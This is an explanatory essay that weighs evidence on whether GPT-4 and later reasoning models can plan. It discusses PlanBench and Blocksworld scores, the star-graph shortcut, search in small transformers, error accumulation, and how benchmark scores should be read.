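Too little computation per token was probably not GPT-4's main obstacle on ordinary Blocksworld problems. If it had been, writing out the intermediate states should have helped a lot, but it barely did. Lack of computation may have mattered more on the small grids, where writing each new position made a clear difference.

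### Can correct text teach a shortcut?

During training, a model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else. Bachmann and Nagarajan think this can stop a model from learning to look ahead, and they designed a small route-finding task to demonstrate it.

The map is a star, with several separate paths leading out from a central node. The goal is at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the links in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the model has to write the route. Suppose that the start is 7, the goal is 58 and the links are 23→9, 7→12, 60→4, 81→23, 35→60, 7→81, 9→58 and 12→35. The correct answer is 7, 81, 23, 9, 58. Training on this example works as follows:

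1. To predict 23, the model sees the prompt and the correct route so far, "7, 81". It only has to find the link that starts with 81 and copy the other end. The same trick gives 9 and then 58.
2. The model learns this trick quickly. It now predicts three of the four steps correctly without looking ahead.
3. The remaining step is the choice between 12 and 81. The easy way to make it is to work backwards from the goal: 9 leads to 58, 23 leads to 9, and 81 leads to 23.
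4. The rest of the correct route spells out this chain, which could have helped the model learn to work backwards. But the model already predicts those nodes by copying, so they no longer affect its training.
5. The only feedback left is whether the first choice was right. A model that gets two of the three backward steps right still has to guess, so partial progress earns nothing and gradual training has little to build on.

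Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying trick the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that relied on other people's cues. They trained three models on 200,000 star maps each: a small transformer, GPT-2 Large (an early OpenAI model already trained on ordinary text) and Mamba (a network with a different design). They then tested the models on new maps of the same shape. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large.

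| Number of paths | Nodes per path, including the start | Random choice of path | Standard training | Correct route hidden during training | Route written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking a path at random. When the researchers put it on a random path, it almost always followed that path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. The small transformer could complete even 40-node paths once it had the right first step, so accumulated errors weren't the problem.

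Writing the route backwards removes the difficult choice, since only one link leads into each node. With the route reversed, GPT-2 Large solved nearly every problem, so it could represent the answer and learn to produce it in that order.

In the other variant, the researchers replaced the correct route in the model's input with meaningless tokens. The model could no longer copy from one node to the next and had to predict the whole route from the map. GPT-2 Large learned to do this for three of the five shapes. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as we'd expect if it was working backwards. The two models without earlier training failed on almost every shape, usually because they couldn't learn even the training examples.

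So the star task shows a limit on the solutions that training finds. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a proposed counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction can teach any task. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that a wrong first token can lead to further errors because the model, trained only on correct text, must continue from its own mistake.

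It is much less clear whether the same thing happened to GPT-4. Bachmann and Nagarajan didn't test very large models, and they say that such a model might already have learned route-finding from step-by-step explanations in its training text. Blocksworld plans do contain easy tokens of this kind. Once the hand has picked up a block, the next action has to put it somewhere, and the goal often specifies where.

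But with standard training, Huang and colleagues' model solved nearly all new Blocksworld problems with familiar names. This is probably because a fixed rule can solve Blocksworld from left to right, whereas the first step on a star map depends on where each path ends. If the shortcut explanation is right, training on text should teach models such rules where they exist, but should fail on problems that can only be solved by looking ahead.

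### Can a small transformer learn to search?

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on only the difficult choice. Each model read a list of one-way links, a start and a goal, and had to name the next node on a route between them. The input never included any part of the answer, so the model couldn't use the copying trick.

The choice of training maps made a large difference. Most random maps require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to look further. The researchers then generated maps on which searches of every length up to 20 steps were equally common and simple shortcuts didn't work. After 883 million examples, a network with only six layers was almost always right on maps of up to 41 nodes. Another network, trained on searches of up to 12 steps, could also handle searches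 of 13 and 14 steps, but not longer ones.

The researchers traced how the trained networks did this. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges some of these sets. If earlier layers have computed that B is four steps from A and C is four steps from B, the next layer can compute that C is eight steps from A. The distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could in theory handle 64 steps. A fixed number of layers therefore restricts search less than it might seem to, and a transformer can learn to search before it writes its first token.

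However, with the size of the network fixed, a smaller share of training runs succeeded as the maps grew. Making the network bigger didn't help on maps of 31 nodes. Models that could write out the steps of a search needed fewer layers, but they also had more trouble with larger maps. Saparov and colleagues infer that scale alone won't produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models might behave differently. GPT-4 is vastly larger than these networks, so their conclusion may not apply to it.

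These results also suggest that the failure on star maps depends on the data and the set-up, not only on the copying trick. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that GPT-2 Large still guessed when they trained it to predict only the first node. But Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to make the same sort of choice, and one trained only on star maps did reasonably well on the balanced ones. These networks trained on over 4,000 times as many examples, with short and long searches mixed together, and their design let every token draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. GPT-4 was trained on an enormous amount of text, but probably little of it required long searches with every shortcut removed.

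### Does GPT-4 reuse fragments of familiar computations?

A model can also get a multi-step answer right by stitching together pieces it has seen before. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested this idea on three tasks whose difficulty they could increase gradually:

- multiplying numbers of up to five digits
- logic puzzles in which clues reveal who lives in which house and, for example, what car they own
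- choosing numbers from a list to get the highest total, without choosing two neighbours

The last task comes closest to planning, because each choice rules out others. In the list 4, 5, 4, taking the 5 first gives a total of 5, while skipping it and taking both 4s gives 8.

GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right with no example in the prompt. On all three tasks, its accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. Adding solved examples to the prompt made little difference. Examples that also showed the working helped, but the benefit disappeared as the problems grew.

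The researchers also compared GPT-4's written working with the correct calculation, step by step. Early steps were nearly all correct, but the share of later steps reached without an earlier error fell towards zero. In most of the wrong steps, GPT-4 calculated correctly but from wrong inputs. So it could usually perform a single operation but couldn't complete a long chain of them without mistakes.

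Researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to see whether more training would help. It solved almost all new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included the intermediate steps. Another $50,000 of training on questions and answers didn't change that.

The researchers counted how often each step in a model's working, together with everything leading up to it, occurred in the training examples they had prepared. The steps behind correct answers occurred much more often than the steps behind wrong ones. This supports fragment matching, but it is only a correlation, and simpler calculations would be both more common in training and easier to get right. Stronger evidence comes from the trained GPT-3's attempts to multiply four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it hadn't practised with written working. Of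 its correct answers, 82.3% followed working with at least one error, so those answers can't have come from the written calculation alone.

Some parts of an answer can be found without the full calculation. For example, the product of 347 and 682 must end in 4 because 7 × 2 = 14. Dziri and colleagues found that models learn such patterns, which can make a wrong answer look nearly right.

They add a mathematical argument about errors in long calculations. Let *ε* be the chance of a mistake at each step and *c* the highest chance of getting back to a correct result after one. As the number of steps grows, the upper bound on the success rate falls towards

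*c* / (*c* + *ε*).

With a 2% error rate and a 0.1% chance of recovery, the chance of a correct answer on a long problem is about 5%. If checking raised the chance of recovery to 10%, it would be 83%. So the argument supports the prediction that a model that never checks its work will fail on long problems, but it isn't specific to next-token training, because it applies equally to a person or any other imperfect calculator.

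Dziri and colleagues also note that transformers can in principle perform all three tasks, so formal limits on what a transformer can compute don't explain GPT-4's failures. An inability to plan may not explain them either, since long multiplication involves no choice between alternatives.

### Which explanation fits GPT-4 best?

Renaming the terms in a planning problem is the most useful test of these explanations. New names don't change how many layers a transformer has, how early it commits to a token or how much of a plan it can copy from the previous step, so none of those three explanations predicts the collapse in GPT-4's scores. Fragment matching predicts something like it, because GPT-4's training data must have included a lot about stacking blocks and nothing about "feasting" on them.

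Other results are harder to explain by fragment matching. Qwen 2.5-72B still solved a fair share of mostly easier problems after Debnath and colleagues had replaced every name. GPT-4 also built stacks much taller than those in its examples when the prompt taught it a rule. Fragment matching could account for these results if the fragments are abstract patterns, such as "find the block that goes on this one". But the more abstract the fragments are, the harder it is to distinguish matching them from having learned a general procedure.

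The explanations can also be combined. GPT-4 may have learned rules and fragments because they were usually enough to predict its training text, and then lacked the checks that would have kept small mistakes from adding up. If so, the limit comes mostly from training, and a different kind of training might remove it. Bachmann and Nagarajan doubted that reinforcement learning would do this. They found it unclear how a model that cannot plan could discover the right plan from feedback on its answers, when it might initially give that plan almost no chance. Their star task suggests one way this could happen. A model allowed to write freely before it answers could happen to trace the route backwards from the goal, and a reward for correct answers would make it more likely to do that again. OpenAI and others train reasoning models in roughly this way, so those models provide a test of the idea.

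## What do later models show about the limit?

If next-token training explains GPT-4's failures, larger models trained the same way should fail similarly, but reasoning models might not. Researchers have since tested both kinds of model, partly on the same 600 Blocksworld problems.

### Did other pure LLMs do better?

In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* reported how many of the 600 problems several pure LLMs solved in English, with and without a solved example in the prompt.

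| Model | Ordinary names, no example | Ordinary names, one example | Misleading names, no example | Misleading names, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 241 | 138 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 170 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 289 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 205 | 76 | 0 | 15 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |

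LLaMA 3.1 405B solved nearly two thirds of the ordinary problems, and Claude 3 Opus solved almost as many. But no model solved even 5% of the problems with misleading names, where GPT-4 still had the best score, with 26 solved.

Size probably helped with the ordinary problems. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model solved 376 of them and its 70-billion-parameter model solved 205, although the bigger model also belonged to a newer generation. The bigger models' gains seem to depend on familiar words, since a better general planner would have improved under both sets of names. Some of the gain may not reflect skill, because the test set hasn't changed since 2022 and newer models could have trained on text that discusses it.

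The solved example clearly lowered the ordinary score of five of the seven models. LLaMA 3 70B's successes fell by more than half. A system that planned from the stated rules would have no reason to do worse after seeing a correct plan.

These results suggest that Lin's conclusion also applies to pure LLMs somewhat newer than GPT-4. But the near-zero scores are partly due to the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better on renamed problems when it had 16 solved examples, as did Qwen 2.5-72B on renamed problems that were mostly easier and used short labels.

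### What changed with o1?

The same researchers tested o1-preview (an early version of o1) and the smaller o1-mini about a week after their release. A month later, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) added more domains. None of the prompts in the table included a solved example.

| Test | Problems | GPT-4 | o1-mini | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, ordinary names | 600 | 35.0% | 56.7% | 97.8% (587) |
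| Blocksworld, misleading names | 600 | 0.2% | 19.2% | 52.8% (317) |
| Blocksworld, random names | 600 | 0% | 3.5% | 37.3% (224) |
| Logistics, ordinary names | 200 | 7.5% | – | 94% |
| Logistics, random names | 200 | – | – | 52% |
| Larger Blocksworld problems | 110 | – | 0.9% | 23.6% |
| Sokoban | 55 | – | 10.9% | 12.7% |

The largest change from earlier models came on problems with random names. o1-preview solved 224 of these, a kind of problem on which GPT-4 had solved none. The researchers generated new strings in case o1's training data included the published misleading vocabulary. The comparison isn't exact, because o1 was given the full rules in PDDL, while GPT-4 had them in English.

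o1-preview needed much more computation to do so. On average, it took 40 seconds for an ordinary problem and 111 seconds for one with random names. A hundred problems cost about $42, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4.

o1-preview did much worse on longer problems. It solved 26 of the 110 larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks and whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 actions. Most of the ones it solved needed fewer than 28. A constant error rate per action can't explain this drop, because a model that solves 97.8% of eight-action problems would then solve about 92% of thirty-action problems. Either errors became more frequent as the number of blocks grew, or o1-preview ran out of reasoning tokens. The researchers suspected that the early version had a cap on them.

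When a program checked o1-preview's plans and told it what was wrong with them, the success rate on these problems rose to 98.2% within seven rounds. Eight independent attempts at the original success rate would solve only about 88%, so o1-preview seems to have used the feedback. It could evidently find a valid plan, but not reliably without help.

Sokoban is a harder test of looking ahead than Blocksworld, where every mistake can be undone. A Sokoban player pushes boxes around a small grid and can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. o1-preview solved 7 of the 55 Sokoban problems and LLaMA 3.1 405B solved none.

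### Why did o1 miss impossible problems?

The researchers also made 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible by adding one more condition to the goal. o1-preview correctly said that 27% of them had no solution. In 19% of cases it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the other 54% it wrote out a full plan that couldn't work. With random names, it identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly said that 11.5% of the solvable ones had no solution.

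The task doesn't require search, although failing it sounds like a failure to search. If the table has room for every block, any physically possible arrangement can be reached from any other. An impossible goal must therefore contradict itself, for example by requiring two blocks to sit directly on the same block. A careful reader could spot the contradiction without simulating any actions.

The full plans are still evidence against reliable planning. A planner that worked out the final state and compared it with the goal would have detected that part of the goal was unmet. In more than half the cases, o1-preview either didn't make that comparison or got it wrong.

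### Does Lin's verdict on o1 fit these results?

Lin concludes in *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?* that reasoning models through o1 probably can't plan for a nontrivial number of steps either. The sharp drop on longer problems and the low Sokoban score fit that conclusion. It is harder to reconcile with the hundreds of renamed problems that o1-preview solved, many of which must have needed several actions. If six or eight actions count as nontrivial, the case against o1 is much weaker than the case against GPT-4, which solved almost none of the renamed problems.

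o1's results on the renamed problems don't prove that it plans ahead, since it could have been following a fixed rule. OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it did.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4 with both o1 models in a small test of about ten problems in each of six domains. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40% of the problems and o1-preview solved all of them. In Tyreworld, which involves changing tyres, GPT-4 solved 10% and o1-preview again solved all of them.

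None of the models solved any problems in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor. GPT-4 broke a rule in nine of its ten attempts. o1-preview broke a rule in three, and in the other seven its steps were legal but the plan didn't reach the goal. So o1-preview was better at working out which actions were possible, and most of its failures came from choosing poorly among them. Ten problems per domain are too few for precise comparisons, but the drop from nine attempts with a broken rule to three is large.

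### Can newer models compete with classical planners?

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model got the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the plan. The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the tasks again.

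| Solver | Type | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Pure LLM | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Pure LLM | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning model | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning model | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reasoning model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu was the best of three classical planners, each of which had 30 minutes per task on an ordinary processor.

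GPT-4 wasn't in this study, and its score can't be inferred from GPT-3.5's score of zero. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 actions, while the competition tasks have up to 477 blocks and some of the plans exceed 1,000 actions. A model could therefore solve many PlanBench problems and almost none of the competition tasks. The closest substitute for GPT-4 is GPT-4.1, a pure LLM from 2025. It solved 20 tasks with the original names, but none of those 20 when the names changed.

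Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 of 245, possibly because it recognised the puzzles behind the random strings and recalled how to solve them. Corrêa and colleagues checked its written reasoning for this and found that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains.

| Domains | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Four that Gemini recognised | 104 of 180 | 97 of 180 |
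| Four that it didn't recognise | 141 of 180 | 134 of 180 |

The total fell by seven in both groups. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had relied mainly on recognising the domains, the total should have fallen far more for the unrecognised ones. The model must have worked largely from the stated rules, which GPT-4 seemed unable to do.

However, a model can work from the rules without comparing where different actions would lead. In Blocksworld, Gemini often followed a fixed rule of putting every block on the table and then building upwards. GPT-5's longest valid plan had 1,729 actions, but it was for an elevator problem that can be solved by carrying passengers one at a time. The models also did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action.

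Sokoban again offers better evidence of planning, because no simple rule solves it in general. Of the 45 Sokoban tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, and GPT-5 solved 15 and 7. Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The models' scores are hard to explain unless they look ahead to some extent, though the easiest tasks may not require looking far ahead.

### Do short plans show that a model compared alternatives?

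A fixed rule often produces a longer plan than necessary, so Google DeepMind researchers examined the length of plans from their own Gemini 3 Pro in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). In these Blocksworld problems, the model had to dig certain blocks out of many towers and stack them in a new one. In the main version, each tower held at most one of these target blocks, and the one that would form the base of the new tower already stood on the table.

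If *T* is the set of target blocks and depth(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of *b*, the shortest plan has

2 × Σ depth(*b*) + 2 × (|*T*| − 1)

actions, where the sum covers every block in *T*. With three targets under four, two and three blocks, that comes to 2 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 22. Moving each obstacle to the table takes two actions, as does moving every target except the bottom one.

Gemini produced optimal plans for some problems with over 100 target blocks. It had to find the right tower in a scrambled list of facts, a task similar to choosing the right path on a star map. The researchers also rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks. Gemini still found optimal plans, but began to fail intermittently at around 90 targets.

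The paper describes Gemini as tracking the optimum almost perfectly, but by the paper's own totals, only slightly more than a third of Gemini's valid plans were optimal. Gemini solved about 58% of the main problems and found an optimal plan for 21%.

Even the optimal plans don't show that Gemini compared alternatives. With one target per tower, the formula also gives a procedure for producing the shortest plan, which is to clear the blocks above each target in turn and then put the target in its place. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, clearing one could affect the other, and this procedure no longer guaranteed the shortest plan. Gemini's success rate stayed at about 58%, but the share of problems it solved optimally fell to 10%. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. We'd expect this from a model that carries out a good strategy accurately but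 has trouble finding a better one when the structure changes.

Results for other recent models vary widely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without an outside planner, Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld and GPT-5.4 scored 33.3%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over four PlanBench sets, far below the 77% of the smaller, older GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.4 may have done less reasoning before it answered, which would explain why it scored lower than GPT-5-mini. The grading is less reliable than VAL's, because a language model compared each answer with a reference plan.

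GPT-5.4 could evidently interpret the Mystery Blocksworld rules. The success rate was 100% when it wrote a formal description of the problem, the system repaired errors in that description, and a classical planner found the solution.

### Do names still matter to reasoning models?

Some names may be harder for a model than random strings. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that would make a reasoning model fail, rewarding it whenever the reasoning model did not reach the goal. A program confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows success rates in Blocksworld for two reasoning models from 2025.

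| Names | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Chosen to cause failure | 33% | 40% |

These models evidently still rely on words. But the study also included a version of the cleaner translation experiment, which was never done with GPT-4. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what each invented name meant, rewrote the problem using its translations and gave it back to the model. In a simple grid task, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings and then planned well, even with sets of names that had made it fail before. It had somewhat more trouble with the meanings in Blocksworld but still recovered most of them.

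DeepSeek-R1 could therefore translate and plan separately but often couldn't do both at once. This weakens the argument from renaming. GPT-4 may have had a different problem, though, because its performance fell much more sharply and a full translation key barely helped it.

### Which skills does reasoning improve?

Most comparisons between pure LLMs and reasoning models involve different networks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test by having the same models either answer directly or reason first. They tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, on 1,040 questions about parts of planning.

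The researchers then looked for the hidden abilities that best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The simplest good fit had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂. Each question has a difficulty *b*₁ and *b*₂ on the two scales, and the chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. Because the model multiplies the two parts, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A 90% chance on one part and a 10% chance on the other give only 9%.

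The first ability is working out which actions are possible now and what state they lead to. It improved with model size and with reasoning. The second is working out whether something can ever become true, and which facts must become true at some point in every valid plan. In the earlier three-block example, "the hand holds B" is such a fact, because B has to move. This second ability hardly improved, even when the models could keep files of visited states and dead ends.

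Reasoning thus seems to help these models apply the transition function more than it helps them judge the outcomes of whole sets of possible futures. The models weren't asked to produce complete plans in this study. They are also much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so their ability to judge those outcomes may still improve at larger scales.

### What follows for GPT-4?

Reasoning models still write one token at a time, so writing from left to right doesn't by itself prevent a language model from solving these problems. They differ from earlier models mainly in their training and in the computation they do before answering. Further training can help even without a new design. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports substantial gains over the first three generations of a model in three competition domains. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of training and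 computation in the leading models, which may also differ from GPT-4 in size and data.

Their success doesn't refute Lin's claim, which is about what GPT-4 could do with the training it had. Training can give a later network an ability that an earlier one lacked.

The scores don't show whether GPT-4 had the ability all along and later training only taught models to use it. The researchers who tested o1 guess that OpenAI built it by modifying GPT-4o, which solved 213 of the ordinary problems and none with misleading names. If they are right, further training and longer reasoning turned a weak solver into a strong one without starting from a new network. But that training could have drawn out a skill GPT-4o already had, taught it a new one or done some of both, and the scores would look the same in each case. When GPT-4 itself was prompted to write out every state, it solved only eight more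 ordinary Blocksworld problems, so if it had a hidden ability to plan, that prompt didn't reveal it.

The later results are more relevant to Lin's forecast that larger systems could plan inefficiently. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single renamed task. When the classical planners could solve a task, they typically did so within seconds on one processor core.

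## What can a benchmark score show about planning?

A benchmark score counts acceptable answers, whereas Lin's claim is about the process that produces them. Cognitive scientists who study people make a similar distinction between *competence*, the underlying capacity, and *performance*, what someone does with it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of two students. One passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows it but fails because of anxiety.

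For GPT-4, the competence is model-based planning, and the performance is the plan it writes. GPT-4 could write a good plan without this competence by recalling one or following a fixed rule. It could also have the competence and still fail because it misread a rule, the prompt was confusing, its answer was unreadable or it made one slip in a long sequence.

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, psychologists consider that people may pass a test without the ability it measures or fail it despite having that ability, but researchers who study language models almost always look only for the first error. Valmeekam and colleagues, for example, attribute GPT-4's successes to pattern matching but take its failures as confirmation that language models can't plan on their own.

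The distinction also affects the comparison between GPT-4's 34% and people's 78%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Firestone (2020), who argued that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction, and Lampinen (2024) on how uneven such comparisons can be. For instance, people often get instructions and practice trials, while models get no examples. In the Blocksworld study, people also got more help than GPT-4 with formatting their answers. The extra help probably explains only a little of the gap, since nearly half of GPT-4's failed plans were readable enough to pass the most lenient test.

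### High scores without planning

PlanBench has several tasks that a model can pass by copying. The table compares GPT-4 with instruction-tuned GPT-3, using Blocksworld results from Valmeekam and colleagues.

| Task | GPT-4 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A new problem | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| The example problem again, with its goal reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| The example problem again, with part of its goal left out | 87.0% | 77.8% |
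| A problem that the first part of the example plan solves | 65.3% | 17.0% |
| A new problem that needs more repetitions of the example's routine | 28.2% | 9.8% |

The older model solved almost no new problems, but it scored 77.8%, slightly better than GPT-4, when the only change to a problem was the order of the goal's conditions. It could get these right by repeating the plan in the prompt, so the score alone doesn't show that the model recognised the two descriptions as the same goal.

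The problems in the last row require only one routine, adding clear blocks to a stack, so a model can solve them without comparing different sequences of moves. GPT-4 still failed 72% of them, so some of its failures on ordinary problems may also have had little to do with looking ahead.

### Could GPT-4 have seen the problems before?

*Contamination* means that a model's training text included the test problems or their answers. The first version of PlanBench had been public for almost a year when Valmeekam and colleagues described the expanded one, so newer models could easily have trained on that first version. GPT-4 probably didn't, at least not much, because OpenAI says most of the model's training text ends in September 2021. Contamination also tends to raise scores, so it can't explain GPT-4's low scores, though it is a reason to doubt the high scores of later models.

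A looser kind of contamination is harder to avoid, because small Blocksworld problems repeat. If two problems differ only in the names of the blocks, a plan for one solves the other once the names are swapped. If such problems count as the same and the goal fixes the place of every block, there are only 26 different problems with three blocks and 2,104 with five. A freshly generated three-block problem is therefore hardly ever new. Stechly and colleagues point out that planning problems of any size are easy to generate, so researchers can reduce this repetition by using larger ones.

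### Do small slips explain the failures?

Suppose that a model gets each action right with probability *q*, whatever happened before. Its chance of getting a whole plan of *n* actions right is

P(*n*) = *qⁿ*.

PlanBench's problems vary in length, but eight actions will do as an illustration. For 34.3% of eight-action plans to succeed, *q* has to be about 0.875. A model that gets seven actions in eight right would thus fail about two plans in three. The same *q* gives these success rates at other lengths:

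| Actions in the plan | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 77% | 59% | 45% | 34% | 20% | 12% |

So a model can get most individual actions right and still score low on long plans. If this explains GPT-4's low scores on long plans, GPT-4 should do much better on short problems.

Valmeekam and colleagues didn't find that pattern. The appendix to PlanBench has two bar charts, one of how many Blocksworld problems have each optimal plan length and one of how many GPT-4 solved at each length. They conclude that GPT-4 did not necessarily do better on problems with shorter plans. In their companion study, they draw a similar conclusion for both Blocksworld and Logistics, with and without a solved example in the prompt. However, the charts show counts, and the text gives no success rates or margins of error, so "not necessarily" could mean that the success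 rate stayed flat or that it changed only slightly with plan length.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) does give success rates for GPT-4, on 201 problems from the same benchmark with four solved examples in the prompt. The last column of the table shows the best fit with a constant *q* (about 0.857).

| Shortest plan | Problems | GPT-4's success rate | Best fit with constant *q* |
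|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 30 | 50% | 73% |
| 4 actions | 57 | 63% | 54% |
| 6 actions | 114 | 40% | 40% |

GPT-4 solved 50% of the shortest problems, far below the 73% that independent slips would predict. There were only 30 of these problems, so the 50% is uncertain by about 18 points either way, but 73% is still outside that range. If slips were equally likely at every action, results this far from the predicted curve would occur less than 1% of the time. The fall from 63% to 40% is also too large to be chance, so the success rates aren't flat either.

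The experiment with LPG, the program that repairs plans, gives another reason to doubt that most failures came from a single slip. Valmeekam and colleagues counted the edits that separated each of GPT-4's plans from LPG's repaired version. In Blocksworld the average was 4.15. If the third of plans that were already valid needed no edits, the others needed about 6.3 each, and the repaired plans had only 10.8 actions on average. (LPG doesn't try to keep its changes small, so a more careful repair might need fewer.)

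### What would a flat curve mean?

If GPT-4 really did equally well at every length, its success would have to depend on something other than the number of actions. It might misread the starting state, or succeed only when the arrangement resembled one in its training data. A model that always solved the same third of the problems and failed the rest would score about 33% at every length, as long as the problems it solved were spread evenly across lengths.

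A flat curve would also count against the idea that GPT-4 can look two steps ahead but not eight. Such a model should solve nearly all the two-action problems, but GPT-4 solved half. Either it wasn't planning even two steps ahead, or something else made it fail before it got to the planning. In the second case, GPT-4 may have an ability to plan that the score doesn't show.

The length of the shortest plan may be the wrong thing to measure, though. Suppose five blocks form one tower and the goal is to have the top block on the table. The shortest plan has two actions. A model that begins every problem by putting all the blocks on the table would write eight, and could make a mistake in any of them. Its success might depend heavily on the number of actions it wrote and hardly at all on the length of the shortest plan.

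Valmeekam and colleagues' explanation of their finding can't be complete. They say an easy problem is the same as a hard one for a language model because it just predicts the next token either way, but other next-token models' success rates did fall steeply as problems got harder. Hao and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-2 70B, a pure LLM. Given examples of the same length as the test problem, it solved 49% of problems at two actions, 18% at four, 6% at six and none at twelve. In the February 2023 version of their study, Valmeekam and colleagues found that GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned successor solved no problem with five blocks and produced no valid plan of more than eight actions.

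The Llama results also suggest one reason models can fail on short problems. Llama's success rate on two-action problems dropped from 49% to 22% when the examples came from problems of any length. A long example may lead a model to write a long plan when two actions are enough. This could have hurt GPT-4 in some tests, but it can't explain the results from prompts with no example.

The curve has a different shape on the described graphs that Momennejad and colleagues used. GPT-4 scored 99% at one step but 55% at three steps, where independent errors at the one-step rate would have left it with 97%. The extra difficulty must have come from joining links, as we'd expect from a model with a short planning horizon.

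### Results for individual problems

Researchers could determine the shape of the Blocksworld curve with a record of which problems each model solved. AIMS, a lab at Stanford University, collects such records in its *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million responses across 270 benchmarks. The lab has released PlanBench results from Valmeekam and colleagues, which cover 11,076 items and 42 "subjects" and include the full prompts, the answers and the original judgments of whether each plan was valid.

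That is enough to calculate success by plan length for any model in the release. Each planning prompt contains the starting state and the goal, so a classical planner can find the length of the shortest plan. Fast Downward needed 0.149 seconds per problem on average, so all 600 Blocksworld problems would take about a minute and a half. An analyst could then compare a model's success on two-action and eight-action problems with the same number of blocks, which the bar charts don't allow. The release also includes runs in which a model got feedback on its plans, which would have to be analyzed separately.

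*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that every benchmark should come with item-level data, because nobody can judge from overall scores alone whether a test measures what it is supposed to. On PlanBench, for example, an overall score of 34% is compatible with a steep curve, a flat one or a hump, and each would suggest a different explanation for the failures.

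### Why one prompt sets only a lower bound

A benchmark score obtained with one prompt is a lower bound on what the model can achieve, because another prompt might produce a higher success rate. Stechly and colleagues attribute this argument to the researchers who introduced chain-of-thought prompting, although they are sceptical of the hopes that came with that technique.

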